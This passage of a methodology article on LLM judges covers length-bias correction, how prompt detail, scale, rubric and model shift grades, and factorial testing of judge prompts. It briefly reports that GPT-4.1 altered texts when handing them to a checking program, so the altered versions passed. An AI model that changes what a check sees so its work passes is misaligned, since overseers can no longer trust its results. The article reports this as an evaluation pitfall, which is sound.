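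Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they counted correctly. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, had three judges score whether explanations were exactly 35 words long. The rubric gave 8 or 9 points to explanations that missed the target by one to three words and 6 or 7 to those that missed by four to seven, so a small counting error could change the score. The judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a score was above a threshold (a kappa of 0.90), but they could have made the same counting mistakes, which a program would have avoided.

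### Counting words in code

Whoever writes the word-counting program first has to decide what counts as a word. "State-of-the-art" is one word if the program splits the text at spaces and four if it also splits at hyphens. They also have to decide whether to count headings, references and quotations. These choices can determine whether a text near the limit passes. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) sets its counting rule in code before measuring how far texts are from their target length.

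Formatting can make a program miscount too. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), one checker counted eight sentences in a five-sentence text because it also split at the full stops inside a block of computer code. Such blocks also distorted word counts, and the remedy was to remove them before counting.

The program also needs a rule for how strictly to apply the limit. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) treats "less than 200 words" literally, so a text of exactly 200 words fails. For "about 200 words", it accepts anything within 10%, or 180 to 220 words.

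The program must count the original text, not a copy made by a model. The code-based method of Su and colleagues wrongly passed 23 texts. In every case, GPT-4.1 had changed the text while giving it to the checking program, and the changed version met the requirements.

Once the program has the word count, there are two sensible ways to use it. One is to score length separately and leave the limit out of the judge prompt. If the rule is to take off one point for each full 10% over the limit, a 560-word essay with a 500-word limit loses one point, and a grade of 8 from the judge becomes 7. Readers can see both the judge's grade and the deduction.

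The other method is to give the judge the result, for example "This essay has 560 words and the limit is 500. Do not recount." This suits a rubric in which the judge has to weigh the excess against the essay's merits. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) uses a similar prompt, which gives the model a word count and a limit to compare, though software can also make that comparison. Using both methods would risk penalising the same fault twice.

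### Correcting verdicts for length

When there is no word limit, researchers sometimes correct for length after the judge has finished. They fit a statistical model that predicts each verdict from the differences in quality and length, then calculate what the verdicts would have been if the texts had been the same length.

Suppose a judge compares system A with system B on many questions. Let q be A's advantage in quality, d the number of words by which A's answer is longer, in hundreds, and b the effect of each extra hundred words. A logistic model gives

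P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + bd))

Suppose the fitted values are q = 0.2 and b = 0.5. These numbers are invented.

| A's answer is longer by | q + bd | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 0.2 | 55% |
| 100 words | 0.7 | 67% |
| 200 words | 1.2 | 77% |

If A's answers are always 200 words longer than B's in ordinary use, A wins 77% of the time. Setting the length difference, d, to zero lowers this to 55%, the length-controlled win rate.

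The correction assumes that the whole effect of length is bias, which we can't check from the judge's verdicts alone. If half of b reflects useful content in the longer answers, the correction should remove only the other half. A's fair win rate would then be 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or 67%, and the full correction would put it 12 percentage points too low.

The best-known correction of this kind is Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, from 2024, which adjusts the rate at which a model's answers beat a baseline model's. According to *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the formula has terms for the difference in ability, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term levels off, so another hundred words matters less when one answer is already much longer than the other.

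Similar corrections exist for pointwise grades. *NoeVera* (2026), which compares several AI systems, fits each system's scores to the logarithm of response length and reports the score expected at 1,240 words. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and left every ranking the same, so the conclusions don't depend on the correction.

### When a correction removes real quality

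Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons alone can't separate quality from length bias if each text has its own unknown quality. In their model, the probability that the judge prefers text i, shown first, to text j depends on

(θᵢ − θⱼ) + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

where θ is quality, x is length or another visible feature, c is the judge's bias towards that feature, and κ is its preference for the first text. Now add δx to the quality of every text and subtract δ from c. The two changes cancel, so the model predicts exactly the same verdicts. If the judge's verdicts put a long text two units ahead of a short one, the long text may be two units better, or the texts may be equally good and the judge biased by two units.

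Collecting more comparisons doesn't help separate the effect of quality on the judge's preference from the effect of bias. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about this split, even when the number of comparisons rose 26-fold. Software still produces an answer because it adds an assumption, typically that quality and length are unrelated. The worked example avoids this problem by giving A the same quality advantage on every question, but that requires assuming that A's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

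Whether the correction helps depends on how closely quality and length go together. In simulations, the benefit shrank as their correlation rose, and the correction became harmful beyond a point that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up. Results on real texts fit this pattern:

| Texts | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" pairs | agreement with human verdicts | 0.58 | 0.86 |
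| LLMBar, natural pairs | agreement with human verdicts | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval summaries | share of the best texts found | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar answers | share of the best texts found | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The Neighbor pairs contain tempting but wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of them, but the longer answer was right in only 13%, so there was a bias to remove. But this correction used human verdicts to learn how much to adjust, unlike the corrections on SummEval and Nectar. In SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length discarded some of what they valued. The loss on Nectar is harder to interpret because its reference rankings come from GPT-4, which may itself favour detail.

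The need for correction also varies between judges. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements, then added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to some of them. Correcting for these clauses raised the share of the best answers that Llama 3.1 8B found from 0.50 to 0.82. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them all without correction, while Claude Haiku 4.5's share fell from 0.93 to 0.87 with it. Word count would have been a poor measure of this bias, because GPT-4o-mini always preferred the elaborated version of an equally good answer but marked down obvious filler.

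One way to measure the bias is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. The quality terms then cancel, leaving only c and the position effect, and swapping the order can separate these two. If a judge with no position bias picks the longer version 73% of the time, c is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, for that difference in length. The method works only if the longer version adds nothing useful, and the judge may respond differently to padding than to texts that are naturally long.

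The other remedy is to collect some trusted verdicts, from people or a stronger judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted verdicts, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials for each number of verdicts. However, the trials reused only 60 sets of texts, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. Helpful corrections passed only 34% of the time with ten trusted verdicts and 59% with 40.

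## How wording compares with the rubric, the scale and the model

When a language model grades badly, its user can change its role or the length of its replies, but can also rewrite the criteria, switch from a five-point scale to a hundred-point one, supply a reference answer or use a different model. Knowing how much each change affects the grades helps the user decide what to fix first. A few studies have varied several of these in the same experiment.

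### Prompt detail, scale and model in one experiment

The broadest comparison is *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, by Laurène Vaugrante and Thilo Hagendorff, from October 2026. They had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. They combined each model with three levels of prompt detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100), for a total of 120 designs per task. The shortest prompt stated only the task and the scale. The middle one added fuller instructions and three examples. The longest also described each point on the scale, listed principles and steps, and gave more examples.

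At least ten people rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the judges' scores to that range. A judge's average rating was typically only 0.11 points from the human average. The table shows how much the signed difference between the two averages moved when one choice changed and the others stayed fixed.

| What changed | Sentiment: average | Sentiment: largest | Toxicity: average | Toxicity: largest | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale: average | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale: largest |
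|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Across both tasks, the average impact was 0.13 points for the scale, 0.11 for the model and 0.10 for prompt detail. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variation, which fits these averages only if the −3 to 3 scale is excluded. That scale caused most of the impact of changing scales, including the 0.93-point maximum, probably because zero looks like "neutral". A 0 for a harmless sentence is equivalent to a 4 on the seven-point scale, where people would have given it a 1. Longer prompts, which explain what the numbers mean, reduced this error.

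The longest prompt also reduced the average error on individual toxicity ratings from 0.68 to 0.50 points, but on sentiment ratings only from 0.39 to 0.36. People agreed less about toxicity, which left more ambiguity for the instructions to clear up. Errors were smaller on the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales than on the two seven-point scales (0.44 against 0.55), probably in part because the human reference is an average, such as 4.6, which a judge limited to whole numbers can't give.

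The model that came closest to the human ratings changed with the design, so these results don't identify a model to switch to. Five different models came closest in at least one of the 12 sentiment designs, and six did for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four toxicity designs and ninth in two.

### A small number of errors and a large swing in leniency

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the judges mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, and showed them the right answer each time. They tested 60 designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the lowest for any design was 92.7%.

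Their measure of leniency is the share of a judge's errors that are false passes, meaning wrong answers marked as correct. If a judge makes four errors in 100 verdicts and three are false passes, its leniency is 75%. Another judge with one false pass and three false fails has a leniency of 25%, although it is just as accurate and passes only four fewer answers.

Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. The counts below are calculated from the published error totals. Each row covers about 12,000 verdicts.

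| Prompt | Errors | False passes | False fails | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Middle | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Longest | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The longest prompt produced 81 fewer false passes and 150 more false fails than the shortest, so the judges passed about 1.9 percentage points fewer answers. The shift is real, and nine of the ten models moved the same way, but it is far smaller than "a 29-point drop in leniency" suggests. It also doesn't come from length alone, because the longest prompt included rules, missing from the shortest, that one critical error makes a whole response false and that the reasoning must also be sound. A judge that applied these rules would fail some answers whose final value was right.

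Switching models changed leniency more, from 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini's figure may be high partly because it favoured answers written by another Gemini model.

Reasoning effort made almost no difference on average. Accuracy was 96.5% at the default medium setting and 96.4% at the low one, and leniency fell from 69.2% to 66.9%. The one exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, whose leniency fell from 77.6% to 50.0% at low effort, though this was measured on only about 50 errors at each setting. These results may not extend to harder grading. GPT-OSS-120B was equally accurate at both settings here, where it could compare final answers, but Grayzel found that effort mattered a great deal when the same model graded proofs.

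The accuracy figures are also somewhat circular, because for 553 of the 600 answers, the "correct" label was the one that at least 90% of the judge designs had given. The researchers labelled the other 47 by hand, and on those the judges were right only 64.4% of the time. Those 47 produced 1,004 of the 1,267 errors.

They don't report how often a judge changed its verdict on an identical rerun, but the effort comparison gives a rough idea. Changing the effort altered 2.0% of verdicts without favouring either side much, so some of those changes were probably due to chance. Changing the prompt altered 2.5% and changing the model 4.1%. By this rough comparison, prompt detail changed few verdicts beyond the judges' ordinary variation, and it mainly affected which side the changes favoured.

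### Why correlation can't reveal a harsh judge

On essays, the differences between models are much larger. Sunkavalli audited 12 essay judges, pre-registering the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. On the Brazilian essays, the harshest and most generous judges differed by an average of 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. These differences have little to do with correlation, as four of the judges show.

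| Judge | Average distance from the human grades | Correlation with the human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Like the rank correlation, this measure (Pearson's) ignores a level shift. For judge grades x and human grades y, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

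Correlation uses each grade's distance from the grader's own average, so deducting the same amount from every essay doesn't change it. Someone who picked a judge by correlation would choose Opus 4.6, which has the highest correlation of the 12, and get grades 147 points too low.

Trained people differ much less in strictness. On the English school essays in the same study, the two human raters' average grades were never more than 1% of the scale apart, while the judges' spanned 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' strictness still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

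A new version of a model can also grade differently from the old one. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average grade by 133 points, and going from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125.

Variation between runs can't explain gaps like these. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, scores from three judges varied two to four times as much as one judge's scores did over ten runs. Averaging over more texts doesn't remove the gaps, because it cancels random errors but not a judge's strictness. That is probably why *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench results, at its default settings, to differences in strictness between judges.

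The rubric can matter as much as the model. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall grade instead of five separate scores, some judges' grades moved by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human grades, or roughly 140 points. Grades rose for some judges and fell for others.

### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

Some changes to a rubric don't change its meaning. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the five score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. In a separate test, they added a reference answer worth full marks. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human grades. The models they used as judges are now dated.

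| Judge | Order 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Full-mark reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Small | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |

The study has no repeat baseline, so an unknown part of every figure is the judge's own noise. The changes also had little effect on the judges' agreement with people. On the same responses, no reordering or relabelling changed the rank correlation with human scores by more than about 0.03, and some of the changes were increases. The gains are too small and uneven to support Li and colleagues' recommendation of unconventional formats such as descending order or letter grades. Roman numerals, for example, slightly improved GPT-4o's correlation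 but lowered those of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges.

Reference answers are different because they add information about what a good answer contains. A full-mark reference changed the most scores for four of the five judges and gave some of the best agreement with people. References worth 1 to 4 points were risky because several judges tended to give the same score as the reference.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test by reversing the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They converted each reversed score s back with 6 − s, so a judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same grade. Across 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement by more than an identical rerun did in 34, and by more than two scores per 100 in 30.

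| Judge, grading summaries | Agreement on an identical rerun | Agreement after reversal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 agree with themselves about equally often after reversal and differ only in their baselines. But subtracting agreement after reversal from the baseline makes a noisy judge look less sensitive, a weakness JudgeSense shares, so Qwen's small figure doesn't prove that it reads the rubric more carefully. Reversal is also an extreme case, as few people would write a rubric in which 1 is the best score. In practice, it is better to keep the usual direction and, given the trouble with −3 to 3, to avoid a scale whose middle looks like "nothing to report".

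### When a detailed rubric helps

A longer rubric can supply a standard that the judge wouldn't have guessed. In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2025), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues gave judges a general request to rate quality, the name of a criterion alone, or the name with a definition and a description of each score. GPT-4 Turbo's correlations with human grades over eight datasets were 0.414, 0.468 and 0.469 respectively, so naming the criterion helped but the added detail made almost no difference. For the much smaller Llama 3 8B, the correlations were 0.256, 0.294 and 0.352, so the added detail helped more than the name.

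The full rubric's effect also depended on the task. Averaged over the judges, it raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one collection of stories, where the criteria are less standard, but only from 0.369 to 0.376 on news summaries. The judges are models from 2024 or earlier, but a definition plausibly still helps most when the criterion is unusual.

In essay scoring, the effect of including the full rubric text seems to depend on how many grades the model must give at once. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared bare labels with full rubric text for five open models, using weighted kappa to measure agreement with human grades.

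| Judge | One overall grade: labels | One overall grade: full rubric | Six traits: labels | Six traits: full rubric | Three traits: labels | Three traits: full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | 0.601 | 0.321 | 0.235 | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 | 0.592 | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 | 0.463 | 0.184 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.216 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.117 | 0.299 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
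| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.137 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.123 | 0.100 |

The full rubric helped every judge when they gave a single overall grade. When they graded several traits, short labels did better than the full rubric in seven of ten cases, though often only slightly. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of many traits interfere with one another. This is still a guess, because the three datasets differ in their essays and scales as well as in the number of traits. Scoring each trait in a separate call would test it.

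The longer text made the judges stricter in the exam-question test, but it did not always do so here. With labels alone, all five judges were too harsh on the overall grade, and the full rubric brought each of them closer to the human level. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.39 points too low to 0.05 points too low on the overall grade, but became harsher on the six traits.

Two other studies also found that the effect depends on the model. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), a simplified rubric matched the detailed one for three of four models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the detailed one. By contrast, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents' use of software tools, reports that replacing a structured rubric with one sentence cut Qwen3-32B's agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 points. The size of the effect changed when a different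 judge graded a different model's output, and on hard queries its direction could also change.

### No prompt recipe held across universities

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026), tested whether any combination of prompt parts works generally. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash graded 153 psychology essays from three British universities on a percentage scale. Each model used 27 prompts, which combined three options for each of three parts:

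| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Criteria | none, a summary of the grade bands, or the full rubric |
| Information about grades | none, the usual spread of marks, or that plus a warning that models bunch scores near the average |
| Method | grade directly, assess three aspects first, or choose a band and weigh the evidence |

The part of the prompt that mattered most differed by model. The criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in Gemini's error between prompts, while the method accounted for 35% of GPT's. For Claude, the method accounted for 32% and the information about grades for 24%. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 27 prompts per model. The 57% could be anything from 29% to 78%.

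The best set-up also differed between universities. The table compares the lowest and highest RMSE with the error from giving every essay the average mark.

| University | Best set-up | Average mark for everyone | Worst set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini, full rubric) | 6.95 | 10.94 (Claude, no rubric) |
| B | 9.74 (GPT, full rubric) | 11.44 | 13.89 (Gemini, full rubric) |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini, no rubric) | 7.02 | 10.19 (Claude, no rubric) |

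A bad set-up did worse than grading without reading the essays at all. These gaps combine the effects of model and prompt, because the best and worst set-ups at each university use different models, though Corsi and colleagues present them as the size of prompt effects. The gaps are also probably too large, since the researchers picked the best and worst of many set-ups on about 50 essays per university and haven't yet checked them on new ones. Even so, Gemini with the full rubric was part of the best set-up at one university and the worst at another.

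### Where role and impartiality wording probably rank

Most of these experiments don't directly test a role or a request for fairness. Kucia and colleagues called every judge an "expert essay grader", so the role could not affect their comparison. The longer prompts that Vaugrante and Hagendorff print open with a plain role ("You are an evaluator of sentence toxicity") that their shortest prompt lacks, but they also add examples and rules. The British study's warning about bunched scores is a named-bias warning, but the study doesn't report its effect separately.

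*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) comes closer. It compares nine prompting strategies across four open judges and 27 languages. One strategy assigned an evaluator role suited to the task and language. All nine used the same criteria and five-point scale. The table shows the percentage of variation in scores each factor explains. The last row measures how much a strategy's effect differs between judges.

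| Factor | All tasks | Translation | Summaries | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7 | 0.6 | 43.8 | 25.1 | 22.2 |
| Strategy | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Strategy depending on the judge | 5.6 | 1.7 | 16.5 | 24.7 | 29.7 |

The judge explains about seven times as much as the strategy, but that ratio understates the prompt's influence, because a strategy that raises one judge's scores and lowers another's has little effect on average. For instance, writing the instructions in the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Adding the last two rows gives 6.8% for the prompt, not far below the judge's 8.7%, and in mathematics the prompt explains more than the judge.

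These percentages cover all nine strategies, including translation and worked examples, which change far more than a role does. Most of the texts were human-written references that earned high scores, which left little room for differences. In a separate check against human grades, role prompting had the highest overall correlation of any strategy, at 0.483. This is a reason to try a role, but it doesn't show that the role caused the advantage or that it would help another judge.

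The likely order of importance is inferred from the sizes of these effects, not from an experiment that compared them directly. The judge's own strictness comes first when absolute grades matter, because it can be off by a fifth of the scale. The criteria and score definitions come next, including a full-mark reference answer if one exists. A role or an impartiality instruction that adds no rule probably comes after these. The order can change if the role comes with scoring rules, as in the strict prompts that Song and colleagues tested, or if the judge is unusually sensitive to roles, as GPT-4o was in the relevance tests by Mohtadi and colleagues.

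## Testing a judge prompt before using it

The effects of role, impartiality and length instructions depend on the judge and the texts, so published results can't show whether a particular prompt will grade well. Anyone planning to rely on a prompt has to try it on the kind of text it will grade. The test has six steps:

1. Collect documents from the whole quality range.
2. Have people grade them.
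3. Split them into a development set and a held-out set.
4. Vary the parts of the prompt, one at a time or in every combination, and run each version more than once.
5. Work out each effect document by document, then average.
6. Choose a prompt on the development set and measure its accuracy on the held-out set.

### Collecting and grading the documents

A random sample may contain too few weak texts to show how the judge treats them. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, where judges rated texts from 1 to 5 on how faithfully they reported a set of facts. Most of the texts would have scored 5, so the researchers first ran a draft judge and used its scores to pick 540 texts from the bottom, middle and top of the scale. Low scores were still scarce, and only 66 of the 540 texts came from the bottom group.

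A sample stretched in this way no longer resembles everyday use. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that agreement figures from such a sample apply only to that sample. One remedy is to measure the error separately for weak and strong texts, then weight the results by how common each kind is in real use. If a judge is off by 1.5 points on weak texts and 0.5 on strong ones, a sample that is half weak gives an average error of 1.0. If only 10% of the texts in real use are weak, the expected error is 0.6.

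The human graders should use the same rubric as the judge, as the software company Arize advises, and they shouldn't see the judge's scores. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends taking the majority vote of three or more experts, but on a ten-point scale, an average keeps more information. The same guide recommends giving the judge a strict expert persona. That advice is worth testing before following, since strict prompts can push grades well below the grades humans give.

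The graders' agreement with one another indicates what to expect from the judge. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends setting a target for agreement before tuning starts. Otherwise it is tempting to keep adjusting the prompt until the agreement looks good.

### Splitting the documents

Published guides differ on how to divide the graded documents. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from a group of governments, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its split is for tuning any part of an evaluation, including the judge.

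| Guide | First experiments | Tuning or choosing | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 10–20% | 40–60% | 20–30% |
| International Network | 2–5 documents | 70–80% | 20–30% |
| Arize | 20–100 documents for everything | the same documents | none |

The first scheme could split 360 graded documents into 55 for experiments, 200 for comparing prompts and 105 for the final check. In Arize's workflow, the user revises the prompt until its grades agree well enough with the human labels, so there is no independent estimate of how the prompt will do on new texts.

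The first experiments are for reading the judge's explanations. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a judge rated how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, and scored seven of ten conversations a point too high. One explanation showed that it was also rewarding goals for being measurable and actionable. After revisions to the prompt, agreement with the human labels (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does) rose from 0.222 to 0.894. The 0.894 apparently comes from the same conversations, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge would grade new ones.

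Any graded text used as an example in the prompt has to be removed from the test sets. The choice of examples also needs testing. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that examples with too many positive labels made a judge more generous, and recommends trying at least four sets of examples and a prompt with none. Related documents, such as several answers to one question, should be kept in the same set, or the final check will contain near-copies of texts used to develop the prompt.

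### A worked factorial test

A factorial test runs every combination of the prompt parts being studied. In this invented example, a judge grades 200 documents from 1 to 10. The prompt can include a strict role (R), an impartiality sentence (I) and a 50-word limit on the explanation (W). Including or omitting each part gives eight prompts and 1,600 grades. The table shows the average grade under each prompt.

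| | Neither I nor W | I | W | I and W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without R | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| With R | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Effect of R | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The main effect of R is the average of the bottom row, −0.55. The other main effects come from the same eight averages. Prompts with I average 6.85 and those without it 6.80, a difference of +0.05. Prompts with W average 6.975 and those without it 6.675, a difference of +0.30.

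Two parts of a prompt interact when adding one changes the effect of the other. The strict role lowers grades by an average of 0.65 without the word limit (the mean of 0.7 and 0.6) and by 0.45 with it, so the word limit changes the role's effect by +0.20.

The uncertainty in each effect can be estimated from how much it varies between documents. For R, each document's estimate is the mean of its four grades with the role minus the mean of its four grades without it. The 200 estimates average −0.55. If their standard deviation is 1.2, and it is the same for I and W, then each effect has a standard error of 1.2/√200, or 0.085, and a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side, about ±0.17.

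| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | −0.55 | −0.72 to −0.38 | yes |
| I | +0.05 | −0.12 to +0.22 | no |
| W | +0.30 | +0.13 to +0.47 | yes |
| Change in R's effect when W is on | +0.20 | −0.13 to +0.53 | no |

The last interval is twice as wide because it compares two effects, each calculated from only half the grades. It uses a standard deviation of 2.4, which is correct only if the random errors in the eight grades are independent. With real data, the researcher would calculate the change for each document and use the standard deviation of those changes instead.

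Given the result for I, the sentence is unlikely to raise the average grade by more than about 0.22 points or lower it by more than about 0.12, though it may still have a smaller effect. If shifts that small wouldn't matter to anyone using the grades, the writer can ignore the sentence's effect on the average.

### One part at a time

Testing the bare prompt and then adding each part by itself takes four prompts instead of eight. In the example, this would give effects of −0.7 for R, zero for I and +0.2 for W. Adding these to the bare prompt's average of 7.0 predicts an average of 6.5 with all three parts, but the actual average is 6.8.

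*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of format, persona and urgency instructions, uses the same subtraction and calls the remainder a three-way interaction. That name can mislead, because the remainder of 0.3 here comes entirely from two pairs, 0.2 from R with W and 0.1 from R with I. This example has no true three-way interaction, which would require the effect of W on R to change when I is added.

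The factorial test also gets more information from each call to the judge, because it uses every grade to estimate every effect. It estimates R from 800 grades with the role and 800 without, instead of 200 and 200. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), moving from two factors to three doesn't reduce precision if the total sample stays the same.

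One comparison is enough when the only question is whether to add a line to the prompt. Kochelka and colleagues added a line revealing whether the facts in the input were true, altered or fictional. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 23.5% of its scores, compared with 11.1% when the researchers reran the original prompt. Its agreement with people also fell by more than in the rerun. Kimi K3 changed 11.1% of its scores, compared with 8.9% in a rerun, so the line had no clear effect on that judge. Because the same line can affect judges differently, the test has to use the judge that will do the grading.

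Full factorial tests soon become too large, since ten parts that can each be included or left out make 1,024 prompts. A fractional design runs a balanced selection of the combinations. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026), which concerns model training, screens five factors with half of the 32 possible combinations. Running fewer combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, but in that design each main effect is mixed only with a four-way interaction, which is usually small. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) developed designs for prompts that can hold only a few of many possible parts. Their designs give each prompt the same number of parts and use every part, and every pair of parts, about equally often.

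### Why repeated runs are not extra documents

Running each prompt more than once shows how closely repeat grades agree, which is needed as a baseline, and makes each document's average grade steadier. But grading one essay ten times does not increase the number of essays tested. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) ran each prompt 190 times and treated the runs as separate participants. Because the model's output was deterministic, the repeat runs were identical, and the paper acknowledges that this inflated its test statistics.

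The same mistake would change the conclusion of the worked example. Suppose the judge gives a document the same grade every time, and someone runs each prompt 20 times on each of the 200 documents. Counting the 4,000 runs as separate documents would shrink the interval from ±0.17 to about ±0.04, and the impartiality sentence's +0.05 would look like a real effect. Averaging the runs for each document keeps the sample size at 200. For pass-or-fail verdicts with repeats, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can account for repeated results from the same item.

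### The closest average may not be the best prompt

Suppose people gave the 200 documents an average grade of 6.8. The prompt with all three parts also averages 6.8, while the bare prompt averages 7.0. Matching the human average doesn't make the longer prompt better, as five invented documents with the same averages show.

| | Doc 1 | Doc 2 | Doc 3 | Doc 4 | Doc 5 | Average | Mean absolute error |
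|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grade | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6.8 | |
| Bare prompt | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| R, I and W | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

With all three parts, the judge gives almost everything a 7. It grades the best documents too low and the worst too high, so the errors cancel out in the average. With the bare prompt, it grades slightly too high on average but gets only one document wrong. Tiwari's data include a real case of partial cancelling, in which Qwen2.5-7B graded 9.54 points out of 100 too high on average, but its typical error was 18.64 points.

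An evaluator can compare two prompts by subtracting one's absolute error from the other's on each document, averaging the differences and calculating an interval as before. Only this comparison requires human grades, so a test of whether wording shifts the model's grades can include many more documents than people have time to mark.

Good overall agreement can also hide a bias that matters for a particular study. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models report altered facts less faithfully than true ones. The penalty for altered facts was 0.177 points in DeepSeek's grades and 0.049 in Kimi's. Kimi's grades agreed better with people's, but they were too high by 0.35 points for texts about true facts and by only 0.16 for texts about altered facts. This 0.19-point difference is larger than the penalty Kimi was supposed to measure. A judge used to compare groups of texts needs an error estimate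 for each group.

### Matching the length of the control

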